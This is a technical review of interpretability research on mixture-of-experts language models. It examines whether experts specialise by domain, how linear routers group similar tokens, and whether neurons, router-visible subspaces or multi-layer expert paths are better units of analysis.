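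*OLMoE* measures the share of a domain's tokens that reach an expert, which reveals little about the other tokens the expert processes. If arXiv supplied 1 per cent of all tokens and an expert processed one token in eight, arXiv tokens would make up only 8 per cent of the expert's input even if it received all of them. An expert can therefore receive a disproportionate share of a domain's tokens while still processing mostly tokens from other domains.

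Later work shows that context matters too. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" used of camping gear and of sound. They asked six models to define the word in each sentence and compared the experts that ran. If o is the number of shared experts, their score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

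where k²/N is the number that two random selections would share. In all six models, the score was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The differences were only a few hundredths. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, a difference of 0.05 is about 0.4 of an expert.

Context affects routing least in the first layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compares the experts chosen for different tokens when a model continues the same code in several ways. Experts chosen for both tokens made up 9 per cent of those chosen for either at the first layer and 22 per cent at layer 14, the latter being 14 times the value expected by chance. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trend in gpt-oss-20b. The model sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday and programming contexts at the first layer, but the overlap was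 smaller in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's routing looked independent of context because the model had too little training. In the later layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it had just read.

### Two hypotheses about specialisation

A layer has far fewer experts than there are narrow topics and constructions in text, so each expert must handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues call these micro-domains. Diseases, anatomy and medical procedures, for example, are micro-domains of medicine. They distinguish two hypotheses about how experts divide them up:

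- Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, an expert's micro-domains are similar and form one coherent domain.
- Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, an expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated concepts.

A linear router can easily produce the second kind of expert. If the hidden state is a sum of feature directions d_f with strengths z_f, the score of expert e is

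s_e = Σ z_f (r_e · d_f)

A router row of (1, 1, 0) gives its expert a score of 1 when a feature along either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) is active alone at strength 1. The expert can therefore run for either feature, even if the two are unrelated.

One reason Lasy and colleagues give for expecting single experts to mix unrelated features is interference. Superposition works best for features that seldom occur together, so an expert that combines medicine with electronics should suffer less interference than one that handles only medicine. However, related features may need similar processing, and an expert that handles them together could use the same neurons for both. The argument doesn't show which effect is larger, and the toy MoE models can't either, because their features were independent.

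The other reason is load balancing. If a training batch contains only legal and medical text, a balancing loss pushes the router to spread those tokens over all the experts, including any that would otherwise specialise in code. This argument is stronger when a developer balances the experts within small batches or single sequences. It is weaker for large batches such as OLMoE's, which held 4 million tokens. That is enough for 1,000 documents of 4,000 tokens each, which should cover many subjects.

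### Counting clusters of features

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the SAE features that contribute most to each expert's selection. They define an expert's margin as its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts, so a selected expert has a positive margin. In the toy layer, with scores of (2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 1.0) and k = 2, expert 4 has a margin of 0.5 and expert 2 has a margin of −0.5. They estimated how much each active feature raises the margin, then ranked features by how much more they raise it on tokens where the expert runs than on other tokens. A common shift doesn't change the margin, because the margin is a difference between two scores. It does change the cosine between a feature and the expert's router row, and ranking features by that cosine worked worse for small sets of features.

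They took the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The count is the number of clusters that an expert's 20 features fall into. If each expert had one coherent domain, they argue, the count would be 1. If features were assigned to experts at random, it would be about

50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

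The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but cover many unrelated micro-domains.

Both reference values are questionable. The random value assumes clusters of equal size. If five of the 50 clusters held 70 per cent of the features, random assignment would give a count of only about 10.4, and the experts would show no coherence at all. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give the right baseline. The prediction of 1 is too strict. With 50 clusters for everything the model represents, diseases and anatomy could easily fall into different clusters, and the count would treat them as no more alike than diseases and tax law. But with five clusters, no expert could score above 5. Comparing the similarity of features within an expert to the similarity of features from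 different experts would avoid choosing a number of clusters.

Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to at most one expert. Suppose two experts both specialise in medicine, but the first has slightly higher attribution scores for the 20 strongest medical features. All 20 are then assigned to the first expert, and the second expert's list contains weaker features, which may come from other subjects. This matters in models that run four or eight experts on every token, since several of them can share a specialism. It may not matter much if the SAE has plenty of other medical features for the second expert, which is possible with 32,768 features or more.

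The results also depend on the SAEs. They take the residual stream as input before the attention step, and the router takes it afterwards, so the SAEs miss whatever attention brings in from other tokens at that layer. At layer 15 of OLMoE, the SAE left 22 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, the largest share among the four layers with an SAE. Still, the features contain much of what the router uses. At layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, predicting from the features whether an expert would run gave an average F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.37 when predicting from the token's identity.

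That figure fell to 0.28 when the predictor could use only the single strongest feature on each token. Lasy and colleagues take this as further evidence that experts mix unrelated features, but routing to an expert for all of medicine would also depend on many features. The result shows that no single narrow feature determines routing, but it does not show whether the features are related.

To test this without SAEs, they repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, this equals the measure in *OLMoE* divided by the expert's overall rate of use, so OLMoE's arXiv expert would score about 8 if it processed one token in eight overall. Most values for gpt-oss-20b were close to 1, although a few experts had much higher values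 for particular sources. This is evidence against specialization in domains that match the sources, but not against specialization in domains that cut across them.

### Describing when an expert runs

Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, uses their features to describe each expert. A language model writes the description from examples for 45 features per expert, including cases where the feature is active but the expert doesn't run. A second model uses the description to judge which of 100 passages with highlighted tokens contain tokens sent to the expert; 15 of them do. The scores below are F1 values averaged over experts and layers.

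| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp scores about 65 per cent higher than the token list. Lasy and colleagues had reported a 77 per cent improvement over earlier methods in their ICML abstract. The descriptions are informative but far from complete. Their precision averages 0.47 and their recall 0.64, so a typical description would find about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly accept about 11 others.

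The negative passages may also make the task easier than predicting routing token by token, because the expert runs on none of their tokens. If an expert ran on each token independently with probability 1/8, only about one 32-token passage in 70 would have no tokens routed to it. Passages without the expert may therefore be unusual in other ways.

RouterInterp's advantage fits the superposed hypothesis, since descriptions that list several micro-domains should do better if each expert has several. But the advantage could also come from RouterInterp using more examples and producing longer descriptions. A fairer comparison would give each expert an equally long description of a single domain.

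The published description of one expert in the middle of gpt-oss-20b covers injuries such as bruises, technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. These have no common subject, but some of the examples are words that the tokeniser splits, such as "bruis-es", "Le-itz" and "rect-ifiers". The expert could perform a single function across many subjects, such as helping to complete split words. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need. If experts group tokens by processing, clustering descriptions by meaning would make a single-purpose expert look mixed.

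### Why similar tokens share experts

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* explains specialists without assuming that experts have subjects. Because the router is linear, the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

Rx − Rx′ = R(x − x′)

If x and x′ are close, their scores are close too, because a matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. In the toy layer, changing the hidden state from (1, 2, −1) to (1.1, 2, −1) moves the scores from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 1.0) to (2.1, 0.55, −1.0, 1.0), and the same experts run.

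The first proposition in the paper refines this bound. Let Π be the projection onto the r directions in which the hidden states vary most. Splitting x − x′ into its part along those directions and the remainder gives

‖R(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

where ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which RΠ can stretch a vector. If the hidden states vary little outside those r directions, the last term is small. Wang and colleagues call the bound tight, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the actual differences in scores were far below it.

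According to the abstract, similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. The proposition supports only sufficiency, and only approximately. Two tokens with nearly equal scores can get different experts if they lie on opposite sides of a selection boundary. Very different hidden states can also have identical scores, and so get the same experts. The router of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 rows for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so at least 1,920 independent directions don't affect the scores.

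Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens at the middle layer of five models, using 16 sequences of web text. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. They found the same pattern when they compared whole sequences of web text and mathematics. Pairs of sequences from different datasets had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same dataset, which explains why different domains tend to use different experts.

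Their second proposition is the load-balancing result from the first section, that balancing discourages the router from using a component μ that all hidden states share. The reason is that the softmax is approximately linear for small scores z:

softmax(z) ≈ 1/N + (z − mean(z))/N

Averaging over the tokens cancels the differences between them and leaves only the scores of μ. The simplified balancing loss is then about ‖Rμ − mean(Rμ)‖² / N², which is zero only if μ has the same score for every expert. For example, if there are two experts and the scores of μ are 0.2 and −0.2, the average probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is 0.02.

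This makes Lasy and colleagues' argument about batches more precise. If a small batch contains only medical text, μ includes whatever medical tokens have in common, and balancing pushes the router to ignore that. Wang and colleagues suggest this could explain why balancing within small batches removed specialisation by topic in earlier experiments by Qiu and colleagues, but they haven't tested the explanation by training models. The available comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of balancing either. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight have the same architecture, and only DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router damps the shared direction, but the two models differ in optimiser as well as balancing method.

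### Patterns that resist interpretation

Even if hidden states determine which experts run, the pattern of expert use can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave three MoE models solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of expert use, and compared these sets. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 per cent of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model shared considerably more.

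The 60 per cent overlap means little by itself, because two random sets that each contain a fraction f of the experts have an expected overlap of about f/(2 − f), which is 67 per cent for f = 0.8. The comparison between conditions is more informative. It suggests that the solver's way of writing affects routing about as much as the problem does. But all the problems are competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that experts are insensitive to subject.

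Another experiment used pairs of prompts, such as a request to explain a concept in plain language and a request to explain it in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model processed the two prompts. As the model generated its answers, expert use sometimes stayed similar and sometimes diverged sharply, with no way to predict which from the prompts.

In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts for an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. To see how common this is, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, choosing those the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 per cent. Removing the other experts raised the loss much more when the text included answers as well.

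They suggest this happens because gpt-oss-20b starts nearly every answer the same way, so its last layers prepare the same opening whatever the prompt is about. A comparable model that doesn't reason before answering showed no such collapse. The explanation also fits the finding in *OLMoE* that later layers route more by the next token than by the current one. Grouping an expert's tokens by subject would miss this, because the tokens share what comes next.

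### Specialists without special axes

If any linear router sends similar tokens to similar experts, finding specialists doesn't show that features line up with the expert axes. Suppose that code, prose, tables and formulas form four tight clusters in a plane, at angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A router whose rows point in these four directions gives each cluster its own expert. If we rotate all the rows by 30 degrees, each cluster is still closest to one row and gets its own expert. A researcher would find four perfect specialists in both cases, which would show that the data form separate clusters but not that the router's rows line up with them.

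The router's rows don't even have to be learned. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small language models with four experts per layer, two of which ran for each token. Some models had an ordinary learned router, some kept the router's random initial weights throughout training, and some drew new random router weights at every training step. The table gives each version's perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

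| Router | Wikipedia in four languages | English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Random but fixed | 9.81 | 22.69 |
| New random weights at each step | 11.75 | 26.88 |

A stable division of the tokens among the experts evidently helps, but at this scale it hardly matters whether the router's weights are learned or random. Fan and colleagues ran each version only once, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little.

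This result also weakens the claim, in both of Lasy and colleagues' hypotheses, that MoE models work well *because of* how their experts specialise. Experts could mix unrelated features simply because a fairly arbitrary division between experts works well enough.

Fixing the router doesn't stop features from aligning with it, however, because the earlier layers can learn to place tokens where the router will separate them usefully. Fan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for their result. *Self-Routing* (2026) tests a similar idea by removing the router and using designated coordinates of the hidden state as the routing scores. Its loss curves largely overlapped with those of a learned router. Beyond the early layers, tokens sent to different experts also formed clearer regions in the designated coordinates than in random ones. This is partly by construction, since the designated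 coordinates determine which expert runs. But a randomly chosen set of coordinates could have supplied the scores instead, which suggests that training can organise features around whatever axes the architecture provides. The choice of axes would then be arbitrary, even if features aligned with them.

### Routing decisions and peak contributions

The high scores that Herbst and colleagues obtained for one-sentence labels are compatible with mixed experts, because those labels describe only an expert's strongest contributions. RouterInterp is meant to predict every selection, so a label can describe the strongest contributions accurately and still be poor at predicting when the expert runs.

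Lasy and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. When they used Herbst and colleagues' method to predict selection, 19 per cent of the labels for OLMoE experts scored zero because they were too narrow. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, though, because the proportion of positive passages differs and Lasy and colleagues' judge is stricter.

An expert can also have mixed inputs but a consistent output. Herbst and colleagues say that their task experts may read tokens from any subject, and so score low on routing specialisation, but still promote particular tokens. In OLMoE, the experts' specialisation in the words they promote rises sharply in the late layers. Researchers could therefore correctly describe such an expert as mixed if they studied its inputs, or as specialised if they studied its outputs.

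### Comparing experts with other divisions of the tokens

What would show that the experts' own division is special? We could divide the same tokens in other ways, have the same language model describe each group, and compare the scores. The groups need to be the same size as the experts' groups, because F1 depends on the proportion of positive cases. Three alternatives would be useful:

- Random groups show how well the method describes tokens with nothing in common.
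- Groups from a rotated router, with biases that keep the groups the same size, show how much comes from the fact that linear routers keep similar tokens together.
- Clusters of hidden states show how coherent groups can be when they follow the data's own structure.

If experts scored higher than random groups but not higher than a rotated router, they would be specialized, but there would be no sign that features align with their axes. Scoring higher than the rotated router too would be evidence of that alignment. If clusters scored much higher than experts, the router would be splitting up groups that belong together. The rotated router is the most relevant control for whether experts form a privileged basis, since it corresponds to rotating the neurons before counting how many are interpretable.

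*Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) makes part of this comparison by testing several ways of assigning images to experts. On its specialisation scale, random assignment scored 0.01, a learned central router 0.79, and simple clustering 0.96. The router scored far above random assignment but below clustering, although the clusters are specialised by construction.

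*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses text from clearly separate domains to compare learned routers with a reference router that assigns tokens by domain, but treats tokens common to all domains differently. The reference router outperformed every learned router. Lasy and colleagues reject the possibility that experts look mixed because routing is inefficient, arguing that MoE models perform well. The testbed result makes this less certain, because a model can perform well even when its router could be improved. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found that sending each of four languages to its own expert worked slightly worse than learned routing. But their router made one choice for a whole sequence and used it in every layer, so even punctuation and numbers were sent to the expert for that sequence's language.

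## Neurons, subspaces and paths as alternative units

Single experts may look mixed because they are the wrong unit to study. Researchers have proposed a smaller unit, the neuron, and a larger one, the sequence of experts that a token visits over several layers. They have also proposed studying the part of the hidden state that can affect the router's scores.

### Neurons that matter for a domain

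Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation among neurons by calculating the importance score introduced earlier, Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), separately for each domain of text.

The score combines the lengths of the vectors that a neuron adds to the residual stream across tokens. For example, a neuron's output vector might be (2, 0, −4), which has a length of about 4.5. If the neuron's expert runs on two tokens, each with a gate weight of 0.5, and the neuron's activations are 0.88 and −0.6, its score is √((0.5 · 0.88)² + (0.5 · 0.6)²) · 4.5 ≈ 2.4. Tokens that aren't routed to this expert add nothing, so the score depends partly on how often the router selects the expert.

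They used nine groups of documents: code, and chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, each in free-text and multiple-choice form. They split each group in half and selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer for each half. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 6,144 of a layer's 98,304 neurons. The table gives the percentage of neurons that two sets share, which would be 6.25 per cent for random sets.

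| Model | Same domain | Different domains | Different domains, if neuron order never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 48.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74.3 | 23.7 | 39.9 |

Two samples from one domain could share neurons merely because they use the same experts. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of neurons that each expert contributes and assumed a random choice within the expert. If expert e has D neurons and contributes c_e to one set of size k and c′_e to the other, the expected overlap is

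(1/k) Σ_e c_e c′_e / D

If an expert has 768 neurons and 200 of them are in each set, about 52 would be in both by chance. The chance baseline is 37.7 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 17.7 per cent for Qwen1.5-MoE, well below the observed overlaps, so the two samples also match in which neurons matter inside the experts.

That agreement needn't depend on the domain. A neuron with a very long output vector might rank near the top of its expert for any text. If the order within each expert never changed, two domains would differ only in how many neurons came from each expert, and their overlap would be Σ_e min(c_e, c′_e)/k. The last column of the table shows this value, and the actual overlaps are clearly lower.

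However, sampling noise also lowers overlap. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, different domains reach 56 per cent of their maximum possible overlap, while two samples from the same domain reach at least 66 per cent of theirs, because no maximum can exceed 100 per cent. The same comparison favours domain-dependent neurons in all six models, but the guaranteed margin is less than 4 percentage points in the two newer Qwen models.

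"Domain" here covers format as well as subject matter. Free-text and multiple-choice sets for the same subject or language shared only about 35 per cent of their neurons on average, compared with more than 60 per cent for two samples in the same format. Vocabulary explains only part of the gap between same-domain and different-domain overlap. Between 74 and 91 per cent of that gap remained when Zhou and colleagues counted only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occur in every sample.

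The experiment doesn't test whether the neuron axes are better than other axes. If an expert's activations vary mainly along one direction for code and another for medical text, the top-ranked axes would differ between the two domains in almost any basis of its hidden space. Like the sparse probes, the experiment lacks a control that randomly rotates each expert's activations.

### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

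To connect neurons with experts, Zhou and colleagues took the neurons they had selected for exactly one domain. They call an expert enriched for a domain if that domain's share of these neurons is significantly larger inside the expert than in the layer as a whole:

F = (domain's share within the expert) / (domain's share within the layer)

If code accounts for 10 per cent of the layer's single-domain neurons but 50 per cent of an expert's (20 of 40), then F = 5 for that expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for the average domain, 16 per cent of experts were enriched and held 83 per cent of the domain's single-domain neurons. On new text, these experts received 40 per cent of routing choices in their own domain and 14 per cent in other domains. The difference was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the figures were 27 and 23 per cent.

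So the expert index carries some information about the domain, at least when the domains are as different as Chinese exam questions and Python code. This is compatible with the weak preferences that Lasy and colleagues found for text sources in gpt-oss-20b, since those sources could overlap in subject and style.

Enrichment and routing are related partly by construction, because neurons score higher when their expert receives more tokens. After Zhou and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38 but stayed positive in all six models.

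They also tested whether the models need these neurons. Removing the top 10 per cent for code reduced scores on HumanEval, a programming test, to zero in every model, while removing a random 10 per cent lowered no test score by more than 16 points. But they tested each edited model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed, so we can't tell whether removing the code neurons also ruined performance on mathematics. The Chinese results are partial evidence on this question. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for Chinese free text lowered a Chinese exam score from 84 to 77, while removing the same number of neurons chosen on multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, either removal brought the score close to chance.

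If neurons were a much better unit than experts, removing the least important neurons should damage a model less than removing whole experts. The results are mixed. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 71.9 on eleven tasks with 75 per cent of its neurons kept, and 69.0 under REAP, a method that removes whole experts. With half kept, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 52.7 under the better of two neuron methods and 60.8 under REAP. The methods used different text to choose what to remove, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the choice of unit.

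### How the units change during training

Zhou and colleagues tracked how neurons and experts ranked by importance during pre-training, scoring each expert as the sum of its neurons' scores. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when the order doesn't change. Those for neighbouring checkpoints are medians, and those for the whole run are means.

| Ranking | OLMoE, neighbouring | OLMoE, whole run | OpenMoE, neighbouring | OpenMoE, whole run |
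|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons by importance | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Experts by importance | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Experts by tokens received | – | 0.54 | – | 0.19 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, expert rankings barely change while neurons keep changing rank. Averaging explains some of this difference, because the sum of a thousand noisy scores is steadier than any one of them. But noise can't explain all the neuron changes. Among transitions in OLMoE where the ranking changed while routing stayed nearly the same, the largest 1 per cent of changes went in the same direction on a second set of texts 89 per cent of the time.

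The experts are not stable over a whole training run either. In OpenMoE, the ranking of experts by tokens received changed even more than the ranking of neurons. A description of expert 7 at an early checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the finished model. But specialisation appeared early. After 20 billion of OLMoE's 5 trillion training tokens, neuron sets already overlapped by 71 per cent within domains and 21 per cent across them, close to the final values.

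A different measure also shows the importance of individual neurons changing after coarser patterns have settled. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored a neuron by how much adding its output raises the log-probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt. Consecutive OLMoE checkpoints shared about 29 per cent of their top 1 per cent of neurons at 200,000 training steps and about 61 per cent at 1.2 million (Jaccard similarities of 17 and 44 per cent). The distribution of importance over layers had settled within the first 100,000 steps.

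### The part of the hidden state that the router reads

Instead of looking for a smaller unit, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, divide the hidden state according to whether it can affect routing. The router computes s = Rx, so only the part of x in the space spanned by R's rows can change the scores. Given the singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ, keeping only the columns of V with non-zero singular values,

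x_vis = VVᵀx,  x_blind = x − x_vis

The router matrix R maps the router-blind part of a hidden state to zero (R x_blind = 0). For two experts with router rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the hidden state (1, 2, −1) splits into a visible part (1, 2, 0) and a blind part (0, 0, −1). The selected experts still receive both parts as input. The visible subspace is small, with at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

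This subspace doesn't depend on the expert axes. If we rotate the router scores by replacing R with AR, where A is any rotation, the rows span the same space and every hidden state splits the same way, but the rotated router generally sends tokens to different experts. Findings about the visible subspace therefore can't by themselves show that the expert index is special.

The split depends on the common shift that softmax routers allow, where the same vector is added to every router row. Adding (0, 0, 1) to both rows in the example changes neither the selection nor the gate weights, but it changes the visible part of the same hidden state to (0, 2, 0). Computing the visible part from the differences between rows gives (0, 2, 0) both before and after the shift. This correction removes at most one dimension, but that dimension could matter if the average row points along a strong component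 shared by all hidden states.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each part to predict the token's highest-scoring expert, in six models:

| Part of the hidden state | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They conclude that the visible part drives the current choice but becomes irrelevant at the next layer, where a new signal that the experts prepare in the blind part replaces it. The 99 per cent accuracy follows from the algebra, since a linear classifier can copy the router. The 35 per cent accuracy suggests that the visible part is still relevant at the next layer, since guessing among 32 to 128 evenly used experts would be right 1 to 3 per cent of the time. The blind part also has many more dimensions, so we would expect it to predict most things better. A random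 subspace as small as the visible one would be a fairer comparison.

The same problem affects their finding that the visible part changes more between layers. If the hidden state didn't change at all and two routers read random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space, the cosine would be about 128/2,048 = 0.06 between the two visible parts and about 0.94 between the blind parts. Ye and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.90 for the blind parts and much less for the visible ones. This suggests that successive routers read different directions, but untrained routers would too.

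They also found that language, token identity and position were easier to predict from the blind part, especially in the middle layers. Dimension could again be part of the reason. The change with depth is more informative, because each part's dimension stays nearly the same from layer to layer. This change also agrees with routing measurements in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, where identical tokens had an expert overlap of 0.83 at the first layer and a lower overlap in the middle layers, as context began to matter more.

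### Routers and large coordinates

Ye and colleagues also examined which coordinates of the residual stream the routers use. They compared each coordinate's average absolute value with the router's average absolute weight on it. The correlation was about 0.6 across models and layers, so routers tend to give the largest weights to coordinates with large values.

They then trained classifiers on only the 2 per cent of coordinates with the largest values. These classifiers predicted the top expert with about 30 to 80 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and layer, while classifiers using a random 2 per cent of coordinates rarely exceeded 5 per cent. In OLMoE, 40 of the 2,048 coordinates were enough to identify the top expert among 64 about half the time.

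Unlike the visible subspace, this result depends on the axes of the residual stream. The architecture doesn't privilege those axes, but Adam can make some coordinates unusually large, and routers seem to rely on them. Ye and colleagues call these coordinates causally sufficient for routing. That claim is too strong, because a classifier can succeed by using their correlations with the rest of the router's input. A direct test would be to remove the other 98 per cent of coordinates from that input and count how many tokens still go to the same expert.

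The result also doesn't show that the expert axes are meaningful. A router could read 40 special coordinates and still place arbitrary boundaries in the space they span.

### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues' main proposal is to interpret expert paths, the sequences of a token's top experts over several layers. They recorded paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese, another words for "overseas", and another brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths in type annotations, before lists and in times of day.

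They describe the published groups as representative of thousands, but give no score for the actual expert paths. Their quantitative test used clusters instead of experts. At each layer, they ran k-means separately on the visible part, the blind part and the full hidden state. This assigned each token to the nearest of 32 cluster centres, a number chosen to match the number of experts. They then grouped tokens that had the same cluster at all nine layers. For each of the three, they sampled 100 groups, discarded the few that an automated judge found uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining group.

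| Clustering of | Groups judged interpretable | Distinct tokens in ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Full hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

Groups from the blind subspace mostly repeat one token, so they are easy to interpret but uninformative. Groups from the visible subspace contain different words with a common function, which is good evidence that this subspace emphasises something other than token identity.

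This result is less direct evidence about experts. The clustering never uses the router's boundaries, and rotating the visible subspace would leave every distance, and so every cluster, unchanged. The result is therefore evidence for the subspace that the rows span, not for the individual rows. A random 32-dimensional projection would also blur differences between tokens and could put more distinct words in each group. The missing comparison is whether a judge would find those groups equally coherent.

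### Coherence from finer division

Paths divide tokens far more finely than single experts do. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, paths, even counting only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs at each layer. A division this fine can produce coherent groups of tokens even when each expert handles a wide mix of them.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million tokens concern exhibitions, and that each of nine layers sends 70 per cent of them to one expert. If the router uses all 32 experts in a layer equally, these 700 tokens are only about 0.2 per cent of the 312,500 that the expert receives. If the layers chose independently, about 40 exhibition tokens would pass through all nine of these experts, and the expected number of unrelated tokens on the same path would be almost zero. The path would look monosemantic although every expert on it is mixed, and it would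 miss 96 per cent of the exhibition tokens.

Real layers are less independent than this, but the trade-off remains. To evaluate a path as a unit, we need to know both how consistent its tokens are and how many of a concept's tokens follow it, but Ye and colleagues report only the consistency. Their clustering test also supports the simpler explanation. Even clustering on the blind part, which has no effect on routing, gave groups that nearly always passed the judge. Coherence therefore doesn't distinguish router-based groups from other similarly fine groups, but the variety of words in a group might.

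### Path-Constrained MoE

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted the paths tokens take through their own models, which have 24 layers of 16 experts. They report that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, and that frequent paths specialise in punctuation, names, verbs of speech or expressions of time.

The fraction is small mainly because there are so few tokens. In a standard model, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths, or about 1.15 tokens per path. Every path not unique to one token has at least two, so at least 2 · 6.26 − 7.18 ≈ 5.3 million tokens, or 74 per cent, must have had a path to themselves. The entropy of the paths was 22.20 bits, close to the 22.78 bits it would be if every token had its own path. The specialised paths in the published examples are the most frequent ones, so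 they can't describe what happens to most tokens.

Gu and colleagues propose PathMoE, in which neighbouring layers share one router to concentrate tokens on fewer paths. With blocks of four layers, the number of distinct paths fell to 5.11 million and perplexity improved from 12.91 to 12.29. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 47.5 to 49.6 per cent.

Sharing a router also changes what the expert index means across layers. In a standard model, expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next, because we can renumber each layer separately. With a shared router, the same row selects both, and any renumbering must apply to the whole block. Before comparing layers, Gu and colleagues matched the expert numbers to maximise agreement. A token's top expert then matched between neighbouring layers 86 per cent of the time in PathMoE and 62 per cent in the standard model. Even separate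 routers evidently make overlapping decisions, which is some evidence against the idea that each layer sorts tokens along a new axis.

Another experiment suggests that many differences between paths are unnecessary. Gu and colleagues trained a PathMoE model for 5,000 steps, identified its most frequent paths, and allowed only those for the rest of the 400,000-step run. Average accuracy was 46.2 per cent with 10 paths, 48.2 with 100, and 48.9 with 500, about the same as the unrestricted model's 48.7. Specifying one of 500 paths takes only about 9 bits. The experts could have adapted to the permitted paths during the later training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary trained model could do without the others.

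In Gu and colleagues' larger models, a fixed random router gave a perplexity of 16.14, against 12.91 for a learned one. This qualifies Fan and colleagues' finding that random, fixed routers work about as well as learned ones. The location of the boundaries between experts evidently can matter, although uneven use of the experts may also have hurt the fixed router, since a balancing loss can't adjust its weights.

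Neither paper distinguishes the effect of a good subspace from the effect of good expert axes. The rotated router suggested earlier as a control for single experts would also distinguish them for paths, because the rotated paths would depend on the same visible subspaces and divide the tokens about as finely as the original paths.
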